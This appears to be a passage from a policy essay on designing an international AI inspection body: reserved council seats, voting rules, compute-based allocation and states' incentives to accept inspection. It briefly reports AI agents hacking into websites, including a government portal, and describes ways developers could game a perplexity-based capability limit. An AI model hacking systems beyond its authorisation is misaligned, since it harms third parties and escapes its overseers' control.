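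Belfield would draw states in by letting only those that the agency found compliant import large numbers of the most advanced chips. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost access would soon fall behind. That should make chips a stronger inducement than uranium was for India, which had its own mines. But the offer works only on importers, because the United States and its allies already control the supply. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, so one of the two most important states would go uninspected.

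He discusses votes only for a separate institution, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build advanced AI. He considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by funding, but thinks it more likely that the United States would decide after consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw. He suggests that the inspection agency could oversee this project. The United States would then be the main state under inspection, and without rules for the agency's board, it is unclear how much control the United States would have over its inspectors.

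The draft treaty is much more specific. Its two-member council would set policy, adopt the budget, and appoint and recall the Director-General. Either member could veto the technical staff's recommendations. Other states could join the council later if both members agreed, and the council could invite selected states to its debates as non-voting participants. Only the council members would pay for the regular budget.

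The inspections, however, would reach far beyond the two states on the council. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24, in any member state, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The lower threshold is about a four-hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Universities and small companies in dozens of countries would therefore receive inspectors, and either of two foreign governments could refuse them permission to train a model.

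The draft justifies this arrangement on the basis of power, stating that the council should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". The article that creates the council doesn't make either seat conditional on admitting inspectors. It also requires the council to approve short-notice inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each government's own intelligence-gathering. That helps China and the United States monitor each other, but gives other members little reason to trust the result.

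Work published in 2026 covers inspection technology more than voting rules. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address institutional structure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on devices that are not yet good enough, including on-chip meters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for a UN-convened agency, which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and establish in an initial form by 2028.

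*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for open consultation in which all states help make the rules. One of its models is the UN climate convention, where states take part as equals but have different duties. Applied to inspection, this model would give high-compute states the heaviest duties but no extra votes, unlike a rule that reserves seats for them.

### Votes that followed use at Intelsat

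Forethought examined Intelsat, the satellite organisation, in its research on whether governments could build advanced AI together. Intelsat is a useful precedent because members' votes depended on a measurable activity. Under the first agreements, from 1964 to 1973, a member's share depended on its international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic traffic. Later it depended on the member's use of Intelsat's satellites.

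The United States protected itself at first. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion. This guaranteed the Americans at least 50.5%, which implies that they started with

50.5% ÷ (1 − 0.17) = 61%.

From 1973 a new agreement limited them to 40%, however much they used the system. It had 85 founding members and 144 members by 2000, according to *Open Access to Monopoly Cable Platforms*.

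Under the new voting rule, the board could pass an important decision with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three of its members, whatever their weights. A state with 40% of the weighted votes could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other members to join it to block the second. An AI council could use the same rule to give a dominant state many votes without giving it a veto.

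Forethought describes its survey as a rough note that took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models, so anyone copying these rules should check the treaties first. Intelsat is also an imperfect model for an inspection body, because its members received a satellite service, whereas an inspected state mostly takes on burdens. Forethought thinks weighted votes may be acceptable only where members contribute a lot of money, which suits a joint AI project better than an inspection body.

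### Ten reserved seats, awarded three ways

Suppose an AI treaty creates a council of 25 members, the current size of the IMF's Executive Board according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025). Each council member has one vote. All the treaty's member states elect 15 of the council's members, and the treaty reserves the other ten seats for the states that rank highest on some measure. The next table compares three measures: total compute, the number of facilities that inspectors visit, and yearly contributions to inspection in money, staff and equipment.

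The states are invented and the figures are illustrative. C, F and I each host a few enormous data centres. K has many medium-sized ones. L, M and N have less compute but pay generously for inspection.

| State | Compute (% of world total) | Inspected facilities | Contributions ($ million) | Reserved seat under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 60 | 40 | All three |
| B | 20 | 45 | 12 | All three |
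| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | Compute, facilities |
| D | 5 | 14 | 20 | All three |
| E | 4 | 12 | 18 | All three |
| F | 3 | 4 | 2 | Compute |
| G | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | All three |
| H | 2 | 9 | 6 | All three |
| I | 1.8 | 3 | 1 | Compute |
| J | 1.5 | 8 | 9 | All three |
| K | 1.2 | 11 | 4 | Facilities |
| L | 1 | 7 | 14 | Facilities, contributions |
| M | 0.8 | 5 | 10 | Contributions |
| N | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | Contributions |

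Seven states get a seat whichever measure the treaty uses, so the choice affects only the other three seats. Moving from compute to facilities replaces F and I with K and L. Moving from compute to contributions replaces C, F and I with L, M and N. Real figures might produce less overlap, but A and B would be hard to exclude under any plausible rule. Mid-ranked states should care most about which measure is used.

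Counting facilities comes closest to compensating states for the burden of inspection, but it treats a giant data centre the same as a modest one. It would also tempt K to divide one site into two. Counting contributions rewards states that make inspection possible, including some that undergo little inspection themselves. It would also bring back a problem the nuclear negotiators faced, which was how to value a contribution.

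How much power the ten reserved members have depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members needed to block | Can the ten block? | Can the 15 block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 | 13 | No | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 17 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Three-quarters | 19 | 7 | Yes | Yes |

Under a three-quarters rule, the seven states that qualify on every measure could together block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, cutting the reserved seats from ten to eight would stop their holders from blocking a decision without other states' votes, so drafters could honour high-compute states without letting them control the budget.

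States, however, vote with their allies rather than with everyone who qualified under the same clause. Suppose that D, E, G, J, L, M and N are allies of A. With a two-thirds rule, A's group needs nine votes to block. It holds five reserved seats if the treaty counts compute, six if it counts facilities and eight if it counts contributions, so it would need the votes of four, three or one of the elected members, respectively. In this example, the rule that rewards paying for inspection helps the richest alliance most, although it may sound the most public-spirited of the three.

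Weighting the votes by compute would change the balance much more. Under a simple majority rule, A, with 48% of the votes, could pass anything with the support of G, which has 2.5%. B's 20% would be worth no more to A than G's share. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) makes the general point about the IMF that a country's share of the votes need not match its real power over decisions, and that changing the threshold changes the gap. If the AI council required 85%, as the IMF does for some important matters, A and B could each block a decision alone.

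### What compute leaves out

A state's compute is easier to measure than whether it is among the "most advanced", a phrase the IAEA's members have never managed to define. But a treaty that allocated seats by compute would first have to specify whether chips count towards the state where they are located or the state whose companies own them. Suppose companies from A own data centres in C that account for six of C's seven percentage points. If the treaty counts chips by territory, C gets a seat. If it counts them by owner, C's share falls to 1% and its seat goes to K, while A gains no extra seat because it already has one.

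Both answers are defensible, because C has to let the inspectors in and A's companies risk their secrets. Counting compute by territory seems better for a rule meant to reward access, since only C can grant it. But if C depends on A for its chips, A may in effect gain a second vote. Customers are a further complication, because a company in a country with no large data centres can train a model on chips it rents in C.

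Hidden chips are a problem for any count. The draft treaty's 2025 commentary said that large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet but might soon. It also predicted that Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. A seat rule could help a little by counting only chips that inspectors have verified, which would give a state near the cut-off a reason to declare more until its seat was safe. State A could hide a quarter of its chips and still rank first. India similarly kept eight reactors closed to inspectors and still got its fuel.

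Chips also differ in what their owners can do with them. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains. The draft treaty's commentary puts the historical rate at a factor of three a year:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3^*t*.

At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. A training run that the draft treaty now bans would by then use only enough compute to trigger monitoring, which is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Efficiency gains that every state shares would not affect who gets seats, because the ranking would stay the same. But the seat rule would undervalue a state with better software than its rivals, because that state would have more capability than its chips suggest.

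The most awkward effect is that states might build in order to qualify. In the example, J holds the last seat with 1.5% of the world's compute, and K is next with 1.2%. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, K would have to add about 60,000 to catch up. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each,

60,000 × $31,000 = about $1.9 billion.

A rich government could afford that, and the chips would have other uses, unlike a research station built mainly to win an Antarctic vote. A treaty meant to restrain AI would then reward states for buying more chips. Averaging compute over several years would make a last-minute purchase less effective, and reserving fewer seats would put the cut-off beyond the reach of most states, but neither would remove the incentive.

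### Why not measure capability directly?

Chips are only a proxy for what AI can do, which makes measuring the models themselves appealing. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a way to do this when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to AI's intelligence and to have safeguards in place before each increase.

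Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities).

If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomed the proposal as a good candidate for one measure among several, and noted that it applies to the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text but before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

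This further training is the measure's weak point, because a test of the base model cannot detect what developers add afterwards. A developer could stop improving the base model just before it reached a perplexity limit, then make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Perplexity would be no safer as a basis for awarding council seats. Developers gain by looking weaker under a limit, but governments seeking seats would want their companies to look stronger, and a company could do so by training on the test passages to lower its perplexity score. Inspectors would have to keep the passages secret and run the tests themselves.

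Compute has an advantage as the basis for seats if the treaty uses the same figure to allocate seats and set the level of inspection. A state that understated its chips to avoid inspection would risk its seat, and one that overstated them to gain a seat would face more inspectors and fail their chip count. The incentives to understate and overstate partly offset each other, at least for states near the cut-off.

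### States with much at stake and few chips

A seat rule based on compute gives decision rights to states that create the risk but none to many of the states that would suffer from it. A cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system could harm people in countries that have no large data centres. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) criticises the fact that most AI governance discussions already take place in forums dominated by Western states and institutions, and calls for countries outside the West to redesign how those discussions work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns of a verification system that the Global South "can use but cannot govern".

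A team at a 2026 hackathon on AI safety in the Global South looked for the same pattern in the history of arms control. One member coded 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two states had stronger inspection powers and heavier duties than those with many members, which offered more consultation.

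The project took only days, and another reader might have scored the agreements differently. Its method also records what a treaty contains but not whom it affects, so the NPT looks fairly mild even though it imposes compulsory inspection on one class of states and exempts another. The team treats the pattern as a risk to watch for, not a prediction. The distinction between recourse and the other two dimensions is still useful, because a state without a seat might care more about being able to contest a finding against it than about joining the council. Most AI proposals include little detail on how such a state could contest a finding.

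The worked example suggests that states without reserved seats can still have influence. The 15 elected members can pass ordinary decisions without the ten reserved members and can block anything that needs two-thirds. But they would serve for only a few years at a time, and many would lack specialists who could judge a disputed report about chips. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* calls for money for travel, local research and policy work. Without such support, elected members may be unable to judge independently how to vote.

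Drafters could also let small states share seats. At the IMF, large members have their own director on the Executive Board, and smaller ones form groups that each elect a director to cast their combined votes. Every member then has some representation all the time, instead of a seat of its own once in many years. But states in a group may disagree. At the World Bank, which has a similar system, a director cannot split the group's votes and so casts some members' votes against their wishes.

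None of this answers the deeper objection that being affected should be enough to earn a say. Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy allows unequal rights if they bring benefits that states could not get otherwise. Inspection of A and B might be such a benefit for a country with no data centres. This defence of unequal rights works only if the inspections are real, which depends on the rules for refusals, votes and visits.

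### Would the safeguards work?

If a state lost its seat for refusing inspection, it would hold the seat in return for being inspected, unlike most holders of reserved seats at the IAEA. But someone would have to declare that the state had refused. If two-thirds of the council had to agree, A and eight other members could save A's seat. An automatic rule would be stronger. The seat would lapse if the head of the inspectors certified that the state had denied access for, say, 30 days, and the state would regain it when the inspectors got in. Meanwhile, the state should keep its duty to admit inspectors, as Syria kept its duties when the OPCW's members suspended its rights.

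The penalty would work best against delay and obstruction over minor matters. A government hiding a large training run would probably give up its seat to protect the secret, but it could then no longer vote on the inspectors' budget.

**Recalculating the seats.** Compute can grow so fast that a ranking is soon out of date. If K's compute grew by 40% a year and J's by 20%, K would overtake J during the second year. Recalculating every two or three years would catch this, while a ten-year interval would leave J with a seat it no longer qualified for. The treaty should contain the formula and the inspectors' staff should apply it, because sitting members have little reason to vote themselves out. Otherwise the test may no longer be applied once a state has its seat, as has happened in Antarctica.

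At the International Seabed Authority, important council decisions need two-thirds of all members and the support of each of four groups, which include large consumers of minerals, investors in seabed mining and developing countries. An AI council could require a double majority, with at least six of its ten reserved members and eight of its 15 elected members in favour. Neither the high-compute states nor the rest could then impose rules on the other group.

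The drawback of this double majority is that five reserved members can block a decision, whereas blocking under a two-thirds rule takes nine members. The double majority would make sense for changing compute thresholds or the treaty's definitions, where both groups have a fair claim to consent. It would be a bad way to decide whether one of the ten reserved members had broken the treaty. The Council of the European Union partly addresses this problem in a similar way to Intelsat. Its normal rule requires the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the population, but at least four states must oppose a measure to block it, so the three largest cannot do so alone.

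Barring members from voting on their own cases is fair but changes little. If A cannot vote and a finding against it still needs 17 votes, eight other members can block the finding, the same number A would need if it could vote. The treaty should calculate the two-thirds majority from the 24 members who may vote. A finding would then need 16 votes, and A would need nine allies to block it instead of eight. If the treaty awarded seats by contributions, seven of A's allies would already hold reserved seats, so A would need only two more.

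**Inspections started by independent staff** look like the most valuable of the five, because no government has to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections do require an accusation, and they have long gone unused. In an AI agreement, the head of the inspectors could order a visit, and the council could stop it only with 19 of its 25 votes, so the ten reserved members would need nine elected members to join them. Choosing some sites at random would protect the staff from accusations of singling out a state.

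Governments could still pressure the staff through appointments and money. If two-thirds of the council must approve the head of the inspectors, the reserved members can reject anyone they expect to be strict. The draft treaty gives its Director-General a four-year term that the council can renew or cut short, so an official who wanted to stay would have reason not to offend either member. A single longer term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct, would be safer, as would a budget set for several years at a time.

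Independent inspectors cannot make a powerful state comply, even when they can establish what happened. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council and individual governments for serious penalties. Russia used its Security Council veto to shield Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so either could block UN sanctions against itself even if an AI treaty gave it no special rights.

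## 2025 to 2026: would high-compute states accept the exchange?

Rules about seats and votes matter only if the states with the data centres join. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to compare membership with what it expects if it stays out. It should accept if

*S* + *V* + *T* − *B* > *N*,

where *S* is the value of a guaranteed seat, *V* the value of seeing into rivals' facilities, *T* the value of access to technology or markets, *B* the inspection burden, and *N* what the state expects without the agreement. All five use one scale, with zero as the state's present position. *N* is below zero if the government thinks things will get worse, for example because it fears an uncontrolled race.

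An ordinary member might win an elected seat some of the time, so a guarantee adds only the rest:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *p*),

where *v* is the value of holding a seat permanently and *p* is the share of the time that the state would hold one anyway. *B* is the burden on an ordinary member, after allowing for the influence that elected terms would give it.

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that a leading power has more secrets to lose and more to learn about its rivals, while a middle-ranking power depends more on imported technology and wins elections less often.

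| | Leading power | Middle-ranking power |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent seat, *v* | 10 | 9 |
| Share of time elected anyway, *p* | 7/10 | 1/3 |
| What the guarantee adds, *S* | 3 | 6 |
| Sight of rivals' facilities, *V* | 25 | 5 |
| Technology and markets, *T* | 2 | 8 |
| Inspection burden, *B* | 40 | 15 |
| Total without the guarantee | −13 | −2 |
| Total with the guarantee | −10 | +4 |

If both states expect their positions to stay the same without an agreement, *N* is zero. The leading power then refuses with or without the guarantee, while the middle-ranking one accepts only with it. The guarantee changes a state's answer only when *N* lies between that state's totals with and without it. For the leading power, that means between −13 and −10. If it feared a race enough to put *N* at −20, it would accept without any guarantee.

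The leading power's answer also depends heavily on its rival. If the rival kept inspectors out, *V* would drop from 25 to zero and the total with a guaranteed seat would be −35, a shortfall too large for any plausible seat to offset.

### A seat for a state that can already say no

Inspection would achieve little without the United States and China, so both can demand terms before they sign and threaten to leave afterwards, whether or not the treaty reserves them a seat. This is the main reason to expect *S* to be small for them.

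A seat probably still has some value, because a government cannot credibly threaten to abandon a treaty over a detail such as what an inspector may photograph. With a seat, it can argue about such rules at every meeting and vote on them.

A guarantee also protects a state that has made enemies from election defeats like Russia's at the chemical weapons council. If the leading power in the example expected to lose every election, *p* would be zero, and membership would be worth −20 without the guarantee, instead of −13, but still −10 with it. The guarantee would remove a reason to stay out, though it would not make the treaty any better than before.

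### The United States

President Trump has rejected international control of AI in broad terms. On 19 November 2026 he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend the objection to strict domestic rules. In both versions he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which would include a treaty limiting training runs.

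His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been more precise in September. He supported talks with other countries but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

These statements suggest a high *B*, because the administration counts lost freedom to develop AI among the drawbacks. They also suggest a high *N*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A government that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from an agreement that slows everyone down. *T* is low because American companies design the most advanced chips and other countries want access to them.

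No American official is known to have asked for a seat on an AI inspection body, and Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control", regardless of who votes in it. A defender of reserved seats could still reply that Trump and Kratsios object to being governed by others, which a guaranteed veto would prevent. A later administration might find this persuasive, and public positions can change quickly once drafting starts, as the Soviet Union's did on nuclear seats in 1955.

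### China

China has moved further towards international institutions, but not towards inspection. In July 2026 it signed the agreement to create the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The next day President Xi called for shared rules and technical standards.

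The Foreign Ministry has presented the organisation as a way to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to China Daily. The official announcements mention neither inspectors nor a voting rule. They show that China wants to host and shape an AI organisation, but not that it would open a data centre to inspectors in return for that influence.

The new organisation could be a sign that China values a seat elsewhere more, or a reason for it to value one less. A government that founds an international body evidently cares about influence and prestige, which suggests that *S* is higher for China than for the United States. But China may care less about a seat in a body designed by others now that it has its own. A reserved seat might also seem inconsistent with China's appeals to equality among states, although China accepted a designated seat at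 the nuclear agency in 1984 without apparent difficulty.

Chips would be the more obvious inducement. In November, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's best. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules further, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If China could win access to better chips by admitting inspectors, *T* might be large.

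That offer has two problems. First, Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thought China was many years behind, but every advance would make American chips a weaker inducement. Second, the United States would have to give up part of the lead that Bessent regards as its best defence. Chips would probably matter most to China, but they would also require the largest concession from the United States. A council seat would be a much smaller concession, but would probably achieve less.

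### Talks between the two

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Before the Washington meeting, their officials held exchanges on AI-related issues that China Daily described as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

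At that meeting, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments published statements and planned an AI dialogue for November. The White House did not define "incident".

It is less clear what the US and Chinese leaders added in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In that account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation. Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in military decisions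 more definitely, but he did not mention any way to check compliance.

Washington and Beijing have not needed reserved seats to hold talks. This is weak evidence about inspection, because neither government has yet agreed to admit inspectors, but it does suggest that they have an alternative to a multilateral council. In a bilateral agreement, each state has a veto automatically and neither has to give other countries a vote. If the two governments could agree to inspect each other on those terms, *N* would rise for both, and a wider treaty would have to offer them more.

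### States that could not insist on a seat

Japan, Britain, France, South Korea, India and the Gulf states have more reason to want a guaranteed seat, because the others could go ahead without any one of them. None of their governments is known to have said it would admit inspectors in return for a seat, and their broader statements on AI governance are mixed.

Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. It wanted something more concrete, which is compatible with inspection. Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the September 2026 call for a body to verify compliance, but the call offered none of them a seat, so their absence does not show whether they would accept the exchange.

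Japan, South Korea, Britain and France already cooperate on checking AI models. All four belonged to the original network of government AI safety institutes, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes. The institutes test models, and their governments can share methods without opening data centres to one another. This cooperation could make inspection easier to accept, since it trains people who understand the work. But it also gives the four governments some influence, so a seat would add less.

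The nuclear record suggests that a seat might not be enough. Japan and India both had seats on the nuclear agency's Board, but Japan still held out for better inspection terms and India for fuel. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Modi said that AI governance must include access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and money are scarce. For India, *T* may again matter more than *S*.

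In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, under strict security and reporting conditions. The companies accepted some of the burdens of outside checking in return for chips alone, and their governments got no vote on the conditions.

Suppose that, for such a state, *T* is 20, *V* is zero and *B* is 15. The total is +5 without a guaranteed seat, so the state would accept if *N* were zero. Reserving a seat for it would then give away a decision right and gain nothing in return, unless the supplier might later withdraw the chips. Drafters would do better to find out what each state needs before offering them all the same privilege.

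### Auditors under the White House accord

American developers are already set to face some outside checks, without any foreign government taking part. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

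The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

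The companies hire the auditors, so the auditors' independence is open to question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which operate some of the largest data centres. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

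The accord is still useful evidence about what the American administration objects to. The administration rejects international control, but it has asked the country's leading companies to let outsiders check their work. It seems to object less to outside checking than to foreign or international control of that checking.

The audits could make an international agreement easier or harder to reach. If the companies build good records and controls, foreign inspectors could rely on some of them, much as the nuclear agency draws on Euratom's findings. That would lower *B*. But if the audits convince Washington that it has the risks under control, *N* would rise and foreign inspection would look less necessary.

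### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission gained authority over American developers without offering the United States a seat. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the European market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

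The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer could avoid most of this by leaving Europe, but would lose a large market. Nearly all of the incentive in the acceptance condition comes from *T*, which goes to the company that bears the burden.

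The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and generally leaves out research before a product reaches the market. The Commission's power to evaluate a commercial model does not let it search an American data centre for a secret training run. Europe can therefore use access to its market to check many of the models it buys, but it cannot check everything that rival states fear.

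Recent accidents may show how far the Commission's powers extend. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other developers had reported similar incidents. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption might cover the companies' testing. If they are right, the Act leaves a gap in its coverage of how developers handle models that are not yet on sale.

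### How privileges could tip a decision

A seat might do more than add its own value, because its holder can help write the inspection rules. Suppose the leading power used its seat to get better protection for secrets and so cut its burden by 30%, from 40 to 28. If nothing else changed, its total would be

3 + 25 + 2 − 28 = +2,

and it would accept even with *N* at zero. This is probably the best argument for offering a leading power a seat.

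But the same rules would protect its rival. If inspectors also saw 30% less of what mattered there, *V* would fall from 25 to 17.5, and the total would be

3 + 17.5 + 2 − 28 = −5.5.

That is still an improvement on −13, so control of the rules could persuade a government that was moderately worried about a race. How much that control helps depends on whether the rules can hide a model's details while revealing a forbidden training run. Better inspection technology might therefore help as much as a seat, by lowering *B* without lowering *V*.

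A small privilege could decide whether a treaty wins domestic approval. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. A president two votes short needs a concession that will win over two senators, even if it adds little to the country's security. A guaranteed seat, or a veto over changes to the inspection rules, would address the complaint that foreigners could tighten the treaty later.

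Prestige could also make inspection easier for some governments to accept. India valued recognition as a "responsible state" in 2005, and China has put its new AI organisation in Shanghai. A place among the leading AI powers might help either government defend inspection to its own officials and companies. It would do less for a country that everyone already regards as a leader.

Reserved seats also last longer than many trade promises. Under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. As Wasil recounts, the deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A state offered chips in return for inspection would have to consider that the next US administration might stop the deliveries. That administration could not so easily cancel a seat written into a treaty with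 many members.

### Why mutual inspection or fear may matter more

For the United States and China, the two largest figures in the example are for what each would reveal and what each would learn. Each would learn more if both agreed to be inspected together. Neither would want to open its data centres while the other kept building in secret, however much say it got in decisions.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage explains why mutual checks could benefit even fierce competitors. Most governments do not want AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. If inspectors could confirm that everyone with very large data centres met basic standards, each developer could take more care without fearing that its rivals were taking none. States would have reason to value this even without receiving decision rights in return.

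Fear affects a state's decision by changing its *N*. Wasil points out that governments created the nuclear agency after the atomic bombings of the Second World War had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagreed in 2024 about when and how AI might cause a global disaster. A serious accident could end much of that disagreement. If the accident lowered the leading power's *N* from zero to −20, that power would accept inspection without a guarantee, as long as its rival also accepted inspection.

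The hacking incidents of 2026 have not had that effect on American policy. Trump acknowledged "some bad elements" in AI in the same speech in which he rejected global regulation. Either the incidents were too small, or he thought that domestic measures and direct talks with China were enough. Fear might also make governments more secretive. A government that sees AI as essential to its survival will value its secrets more, so *B* could rise just as *N* falls.

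Mutual inspection is valuable only if inspectors can see what matters. Brundage thinks AI chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because the most advanced ones depend on very few companies. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but find the hundred largest much harder to track. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature, and a dangerous change could take hours or less. If such gaps halved *V*, the leading power's total without a guarantee would fall from −13 to −25.5, so it would need to be much more frightened to accept the exchange.

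For the United States and China, mutual inspection and fear seem to matter more than decision rights, while for most other states technology and markets seem to matter more. Decision rights could still settle a close case, especially where a government faces a difficult vote at home. This judgement rests mainly on public speeches and older treaties, because no high-compute state has had to respond to a real offer.

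### Evidence that could settle it

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Would favour privileges | Would favour other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaties | A state refuses a draft, then accepts it when the only change is a seat | A state accepts before the drafters discuss seats |
| Talks between the United States and China | They reject visits until they have agreed on a council and vetoes | They agree to visit each other's sites without any council |
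| A serious AI accident | Positions change little until someone offers a privilege | Governments accept inspection soon afterwards on equal terms |
| Votes in legislatures | Members who change sides cite control over the rules | They cite sight of rivals, danger or trade |
| Offers to middle-ranking states | States offered a seat accept more often than similar states offered only chips | Chips persuade similar states equally well with or without a seat |

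Draft treaties would be the most useful evidence, but negotiators often change several terms at once. If a government signs after winning a seat, lighter inspection and more chips in the same week, observers cannot tell which of them it needed. Private records of what it was willing to give up would be better evidence than its speeches, since a government has reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever it has just won.

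Before a full treaty exists, diplomats could test whether decision rights make governments more willing to accept inspection by offering the same governments two versions of a small trial. In the first, inspectors would count the chips at a few commercial data centres in each participating country. The second would add a guaranteed seat on the committee that writes the trial's rules. If a government accepted only the second, that would show the seat mattered to it, at least for inspections that put few secrets at risk.
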